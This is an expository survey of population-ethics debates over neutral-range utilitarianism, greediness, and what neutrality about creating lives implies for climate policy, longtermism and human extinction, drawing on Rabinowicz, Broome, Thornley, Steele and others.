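Rabinowicz defends neutral-range utilitarianism by arguing that nobody has shown such lives to be possible. Being able to describe them without contradiction isn't enough. A coma, for example, might be worse than never existing because it is undignified. *Getting Personal* also separates the theory from the intuition. If someone proved that these lives are possible, Rabinowicz would either give up neutral-range utilitarianism or accept the repugnant result, but he would still hold that adding personally neutral lives makes the world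 neither better nor worse.

*The Neutrality of Life* argues against the view that being alive is good in itself, because every version of that view has the absurd implication either that good human lives are worse than very long lives with no pleasure, knowledge or other goods, or that very short lives containing only suffering are worth living. If life itself is neutral, a life spent in a coma may be strictly neutral. But the argument doesn't settle whether such a life is exactly as good as never existing or only incommensurate with it.

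Broome replied in *Loosening the Betterness Ordering of Lives* (2022), which directly follows Rabinowicz's chapter in the handbook.

### Lives that are close to being bad

In *Personalized Neutral-Range Utilitarianism with Incommensurable Lives*, published the same year in *Filosofiska notiser*, Rabinowicz (2022) argues more firmly that a framework with weakly neutral lives cannot also include strictly neutral ones. If he is right, a life in a coma can't be exactly as good as never existing, and adding a brief pleasure to it need not make it good. He concludes that barely good lives must be significantly better than bad ones, which makes the Repugnant Conclusion much easier to accept.

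But the theory has another repugnant implication, which he finds harder to accept. For any population, however wonderful, there is another that isn't worse, even though nobody in it has a good life and everyone's life is very close to being bad.

For example, suppose again that lives fall in a single order, with a personal neutral range from 0 to 4, and compare the ten people at 100 with 20,000 people at 0.1. On benchmark 0, the larger population has a total of 2,000 and the smaller one 1,000. On benchmark 4, the larger has −78,000 and the smaller 960. Each population is better on one of the benchmarks, so the two are on a par. Widening the range doesn't help, because lives just above the bottom of the range will always count as positive on the lowest benchmark.

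A similar result holds for misery. The 2,000 people in Drab, at level 1, now have neutral lives instead of good ones, but Drab is still on a par with Terrible. Rabinowicz had already noted in 2009 that adding bad lives can be incommensurate with adding many more neutral ones. This is less shocking than the Weak Sadistic Conclusion, but it is still odd that ten terrible lives aren't worse than 2,000 lives that aren't bad.

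Some of the repugnance may come from how uninformative "not worse" is. Hájek and Rabinowicz (2022), in *Degrees of commensurability and the repugnant conclusion*, propose that when two things are incommensurate, one can still be close to being better than the other, or far from it. One simple measure is the share of benchmarks that favour each side. However many people there are at 0.1, only benchmarks below 0.1 can favour them over the ten people at 100, and those make up a fortieth of the range. By this measure the larger population is very nearly worse. Still, someone who prefers it isn't making a mistake, but many people will think she is.

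### Gustafsson and Thornley

Johan Gustafsson adopted Rabinowicz's 2009 suggestion and built a related theory on it. He calls weakly neutral lives "undistinguished" and treats them as a fourth category alongside good, bad and neutral ones. Unlike Rabinowicz, he doubts that we can compare a life with never existing. He also denies that a person could spend a whole life in a coma, because something that is never conscious isn't a person. Rabinowicz answers that although he is a person, he could have had a life in which he never became one.

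Gustafsson adds a second neutral range, for moments within a life. Extending a life by a moment in this range makes the longer life incommensurate with the shorter one. On his view, lives can be incommensurate only if they differ in length. Thornley (2022) criticises the whole family of theories in *Critical Levels, Critical Ranges, and Imprecise Exchange Rates in Population Axiology*, and objects to this restriction in an earlier draft, *Neutral-Set Views and Imprecise Exchange Rates in Population Axiology*. Thornley argues that a turbulent life and a drab life of muzak and potatoes can be incommensurate even if they are equally long, since adding ketchup to the potatoes wouldn't settle which is better.

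In the same draft, Thornley reports that Broome also accepts, in work then forthcoming, that some pairs of lives are indeterminately related. Thornley complains that Broome doesn't explain why.

Thornley's most striking objection strengthens Broome's complaint about greediness. Suppose blank lives, which contain nothing good or bad, are at level 2 in a neutral range from 0 to 4. Adding 2,000 of them to Happy lowers its total on benchmark 4 from 960 to −3,040, which is below Terrible's −1,040. On benchmark 0, Happy's total is still far higher than Terrible's. Because the ranking depends on the benchmark, ten people with excellent lives and 2,000 with blank lives are not better than ten people in misery. Rabinowicz's distinction between neutral and strongly neutral additions makes this result consistent but no easier to believe.

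Moving the range away from blank lives doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the first life in a series contains hours of pure happiness, each later life contains a second less until one is blank, and each life after that contains a second more of suffering. If all lives fall into a single order and the steps are small enough, any neutral range will include more than one life in the series, and so at least one that contains only happiness or only suffering. If it contains only happiness, adding enough such lives to a wonderful population will produce a world that isn't better than a terrible one.

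Thornley's alternative drops the single order and assumes, much as Rabinowicz does, that there is no exact rate at which happiness outweighs suffering. Suppose happiness may get any weight from 0.4 to 0.6, and suffering gets the rest. A life with 9 units of each is worth −1.8 at one extreme and 1.8 at the other, so it is weakly neutral. A blank life is worth 0 on every weighting, so it is strictly neutral and can't cancel anything. Greediness remains, but a life can cancel bad things only if it contains something good, and good things only if it contains something bad.

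This is a clear improvement on letting empty lives cancel real goods, but it relies on the strictly neutral lives that Rabinowicz wants to exclude. On Thornley's view, a life containing only one brief pleasure is good, and enough such lives are better than any population of excellent ones, which is the result of the coma argument. Thornley says his view avoids the most worrying cases of repugnance, but Rabinowicz would probably count this as one of them.

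## What neutrality implies for future generations, 2004 to the present

Almost any large policy affects who will ever live. Broome wanted to know whether we can ignore this when we judge policies. *John Broome, "Weighing Lives"* (Shin 2003) reports a lecture in which Broome asked how to divide health resources between the old and the young. Young people who survive may later have children, so saving them tends to add people to the world. If neutrality held in the strong sense, we could leave these extra people out of the calculation, along with much larger changes in population, including human extinction.

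### Global warming

Broome, in *Climate Change and Population Ethics*, cites an estimate by Tamma Carleton and colleagues that climate change will kill about 7 million people a year by 2100 if the world carries on as usual. Moderately strenuous efforts would reduce this to about 1.5 million.

Climate change will also affect how many people ever live. Young people who die have no more children, and rising seas will force millions to migrate, which affects population size too. Broome expects the difference to be large, but he doesn't predict whether there will be more people or fewer. Nothing in human demography seems to return a population to its earlier path, so a few extra people now mean some extra people in every later generation.

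Under strong neutrality, we could ignore the change in population, count the deaths and conclude that climate change is bad. Greedy neutrality doesn't allow that, because the change in population can cancel the harm. Broome thinks a change this large probably would cancel it, so anyone who accepts a neutral range must conclude that climate change is "probably not bad, but neutral". He finds this absurd, and in *Weighing Lives* he called the same conclusion about global warming "incredible".

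Rabinowicz replies that it isn't clear what Broome finds incredible, since Broome's own theory doesn't imply that warming is bad either. In the earlier example, Adam and Eve fall from 30 and 40 to 3, and a hundred extra people live at 3. Total wellbeing above the neutral level rises from 68 to 204 if that level is 1, but falls from 64 to 0 if it is 3. If the neutral level is vague between 1 and 3, it is indeterminate whether the change makes the world worse. Rabinowicz asks whether that is any more credible than calling the two worlds incommensurate.

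Broome writes that once we give up neutrality, we can't infer from the millions of deaths alone that climate change is bad, since its effects on population might be good enough to make up for them. If the worlds with and without warming are incommensurate, it is definitely false that warming makes things worse, whereas on Broome's view this might only be indeterminate. Neither theory seems to justify certainty that warming is bad.

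Broome also considers avoiding the problem by giving less weight to wellbeing the later it comes. Most effects on population lie far in the future, so they would matter much less. But this weighting would also imply that the killing of thousands in Caesar's Gallic Wars was far worse than the killing of millions in the two World Wars, which he thinks nobody can believe.

How far greediness reaches depends on the worlds' total wellbeing and populations. On both theories, raising the benchmark by one unit lowers a world's total by one for each person in it. Two worlds therefore tie at the benchmark equal to the difference in their total wellbeing divided by the difference in their populations. In Rabinowicz's example that is (306 − 70) ÷ 100, or 2.36. If the tie falls inside the neutral range, the worlds are incommensurate. If it falls outside the range, one world is better. If it falls exactly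 at an end, one world is at least not worse on any benchmark in the range.

When the change in population is very large, the harm to existing people is small per extra life, and the tie comes close to the average level of the extra lives. So Broome's prediction that warming would probably be neutral is right if the extra lives fall well inside the neutral range. If they are above it, a large enough increase in population would make warming good overall, and a decrease would make it even worse than the deaths alone would. Rabinowicz notes that warming will also prevent some people from existing, which complicates the argument, but under neutral-range utilitarianism only the net changes in wellbeing and numbers matter.

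### A sacrifice for human survival

Broome points out that many people attracted to neutrality also think human extinction would be very bad, though extinction is only an extreme decrease in population. Whether extinction would be bad matters for policy even if it is unlikely. Ships carry lifeboats although few ships sink, because sinking without them would be terrible. But it makes sense to insure only against something bad. Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, similarly argues that the priority of reducing extinction risk may depend on exactly how good humanity's survival would be.

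Suppose ten people at wellbeing level 50 will be the last generation unless each of them accepts a drop to 40. If they do, 1,000 future people will live. Here are the totals on three benchmarks.

| World | Benchmark 1 | Benchmark 5 | Benchmark 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sacrifice | 490 | 450 | 400 |
| Sacrifice, future people at 3 | 2,390 | −1,650 | −6,700 |
| Sacrifice, future people at 8 | 7,390 | 3,350 | −1,700 |

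If the neutral range runs from 1 to 5 and the future people live at 3, the sacrifice is incommensurate with no sacrifice, because it makes the world better on benchmark 1 and worse on benchmark 5. If they live at 8, the sacrifice makes the world better on every benchmark in the range. If the range has no upper limit, benchmark 10 is also permissible, and the sacrifice is incommensurate with no sacrifice in both cases. Under strong neutrality, the sacrifice would make the world worse in both cases, because the ten people lose and nothing else counts.

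The moderate view gives present people surprisingly little protection. If the future people live at 8, the ten present people could drop to 0 and the world would still be better, because they would lose 500 in total while the future people would add at least 3,000. The radical view has the opposite problem, because not even a trivial sacrifice for future people makes the world better, however good their lives are.

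### Choosing between incommensurate options

If the future people would live at 3, the two worlds tie at a benchmark of 2.9, so someone with a benchmark of 2 will prefer that the ten people make the sacrifice, and someone with a benchmark of 4 will prefer that they refuse. On Rabinowicz's theory both preferences are permissible, and comparing the worlds gives the ten people no further guidance on what to do.

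Broome concedes that his own theory doesn't help the ten people any more than this. If it is indeterminate which world is better, we can't say that they ought to make the sacrifice, but we can't deny it either. Rabinowicz agrees that how to choose is a hard question and leaves it aside in his 2009 paper.

The formula does have one practical implication, which is that decision-makers should pick a benchmark and keep to it. Otherwise the ten might refuse to drop to 40 for the sake of 1,000 people at 3, and later agree to drop to 35 for the same people at 2. Each choice is between incommensurate worlds, but they end up with a world that is worse for everyone than the one they turned down. A single benchmark prevents this by ranking all worlds in one order. Keeping to one benchmark works equally well on Broome's theory, where it means acting on one sharpening of "better". But a government would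 still have to decide whose benchmark to use, and neither theory provides a way to choose.

Broome suggests, only as a possibility, that the intuition might still hold as a claim about our responsibilities. Climate change may make the world much better or much worse through its effect on population, but perhaps we have no moral responsibility towards population and are entitled to ignore this effect. We could then go back to counting the deaths. The drawback is that if we may ignore population altogether, we may also ignore the loss of future people when we decide how much to spend on preventing extinction.

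### Longtermism

In *Essays on Longtermism*, Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025) describe longtermism as roughly the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. Some longtermists want to spend heavily on reducing the risk of extinction because so many people could live in the future. In a 2022 article on William MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*, the philosopher Kieran Setiya replied that this calculation rests on a mistake if neutrality is right. Extra lives wouldn't by themselves make the world better, so small risks of extinction wouldn't outweigh everything else.

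Steele (2022) argues in *Neutrality about creating good lives* that this reply overlooks greediness. She developed the argument in *Longtermism and Neutrality about More Lives*, which Campbell and Torpman (2023) published in *Studies on Climate Ethics and Future Generations Vol. 5*. She considers a decision-maker who can either modestly benefit people who will exist anyway or try to prevent extinction, with a very small chance of success and an enormous number of lives at stake.

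As an invented example, suppose the modest benefit is worth 100 units, and the alternative has a one-in-a-million chance of letting a trillion people live at level 3. In expected total, the alternative is ahead by almost 2 million on benchmark 1 and behind by just over 2 million on benchmark 5. The tiny chance still dominates the calculation, but whether it counts for or against the alternative depends on the benchmark. Steele concludes that considerations of wellbeing may give us no reason for or against the sacrifice.

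This gives Setiya part of what he wanted. Longtermists typically claim that we have strong reasons to reduce the risk, while greedy neutrality supports only the weaker claim that doing so may be permissible. But Setiya can't say that helping people now would be better.

Steele finds it more disturbing that neutrality can cancel gains. She assumes a neutral range with no upper limit. Suppose a climate policy would raise ten people from 50 to 60 and also lead to 1,000 extra people at level 20. Nobody loses anything, but the policy doesn't make the world better:

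1. Merely adding the 1,000 people at level 21 would be neutral.
2. The policy's outcome is worse than that mere addition. The 1,000 people lose 1,000 units between them, while the original ten gain only 100.
3. So the policy's outcome can't be better than the original world. If it were, the mere addition would be better than the original world too.

The same argument works whatever positive level the extra people have, because there is always a higher neutral level to start from.

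This is awkward for a hopeful suggestion by Gustaf Arrhenius, Mark Budolfson and Dean Spears. In a paper in the volume edited by Bowman and Berndt Rasmussen, they argue that theories of population may differ in principle but still support the same climate policies. One of their examples is investment in the education and wellbeing of girls in developing countries. It improves lives now and lowers birth rates this century, but it might increase the number of good lives in the long run by reducing the threat of climate change. Total and average utilitarianism would both favour it. But if the neutral range has no upper limit, the extra future people would stop the policy from being an improvement.

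Steele applies the same reasoning to a question from Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit thought most people would see the greatest difference between peace and the war that kills 99%. Neutrality partly fits that judgement, because the two wars are incommensurable if they differ only in whether extra people with worthwhile lives exist. But peace and extinction may also be incommensurable, which is very hard to accept given that peace is far better for everybody alive at the time.

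Some of MacAskill's criticism of neutrality goes too far. He imagines that ending fossil fuel subsidies would lead to the birth of Bob instead of the less happy Alice, and says neutrality gives us no reason to prefer that outcome. Steele answers that defenders of neutrality can rank worlds with the same number of people by their wellbeing, whoever lives in them. Under neutral-range utilitarianism, the world with Bob is better on every benchmark because both worlds have the same number of people.

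A moderate range also avoids the strangest results. If the range stops at 5, the climate policy that adds people at 20 is clearly an improvement. But Steele points out that lowering the upper limit makes the theory more like total utilitarianism, and so less useful to someone who wants to resist longtermism. She thinks critics should concentrate on factual questions, such as whether attempts to prevent extinction would work or might backfire, and whether building better institutions would do more for people now and later.

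### Utopia, a barren rock and the value of humanity

The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell objects that neutrality can't rank utopia above a barren rock. He thinks an ideal theory would rank utopia above both the rock and Parfit's enormous population of drab lives. Total utilitarianism ranks utopia above the rock but not above that population, and neutrality ranks it above neither.

This is a strong objection to the radical view, but it doesn't work against a range from 1 to 5, which gives a thousand people at level 50 a total of at least 45,000 and the rock 0. Chappell accepts that a limited range can give this result. Still, on the moderate view a thousand people at level 3 would be no better than the rock, and some people will find that nearly as bad.

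Chappell also objects that neutrality would let a good enough party for existing people more than make up for extinction. Under strong neutrality, any party that left them better off would be enough. Greedy neutrality is less extreme. On low benchmarks, the loss of many good lives far outweighs a modest party, so extinction with such a party would be incommensurate with survival rather than better.

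He also argues that nobody is neutral about extra good years in their own life, so we shouldn't be neutral about extra good lives. Defenders of neutrality can reply that an extra year benefits someone who exists anyway. The comparison will probably persuade only people who already think creating a life is much like prolonging one.

Harm to people who already exist might explain why extinction is bad, without appealing to the value of extra lives. Melinda Roberts, in a paper in the volume edited by Campbell and Torpman, proposes that a world can be worse than another only if it contains someone for whom things could have been better. Most realistic ways for humanity to die out would meet this condition, because they would shorten or spoil the lives of the last generation. But if the last people had the best lives available to them and left no descendants, their world would not be worse on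 her proposal. Roberts (2025), in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition?*, also examines Jeff McMahan's explanation of why extinction would be so bad and finds it incomplete.

In *On the Survival of Humanity* (2017), Frick argues that humanity itself is valuable for its own sake, and that this gives us reason to ensure its survival. The reason doesn't come from the wellbeing of each additional person, so a couple may have no reason to create a happy child even though we all have reason to prevent extinction. This would explain why extinction seems so different from an ordinary fall in population, which humanity survives.

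The proposal depends on what we mean by "humanity". *'Humanity'*, a paper for *The Monist*, argues that the concept is hard to define, and that whether and how we should prevent extinction often depends on what we value about humans. If we value our capacity for reason or art, for example, it isn't obvious that only our species could preserve it.

Greediness raises another problem for Frick's idea if the idea is treated as part of a theory of which worlds are better. Suppose humanity's survival adds a fixed amount to the value of the world. In the case where ten people make a sacrifice so that 1,000 can live at 3, that amount would have to exceed 2,100 for the sacrifice to be better with a benchmark of 5. With a million future people at 3, it would have to exceed 2,000,100. So the more people with modestly good lives humanity's survival would bring, the harder it would be to show that survival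 was better. Frick could avoid this by saying that humanity's value gives us a reason to preserve it but isn't an amount to be added to people's wellbeing.
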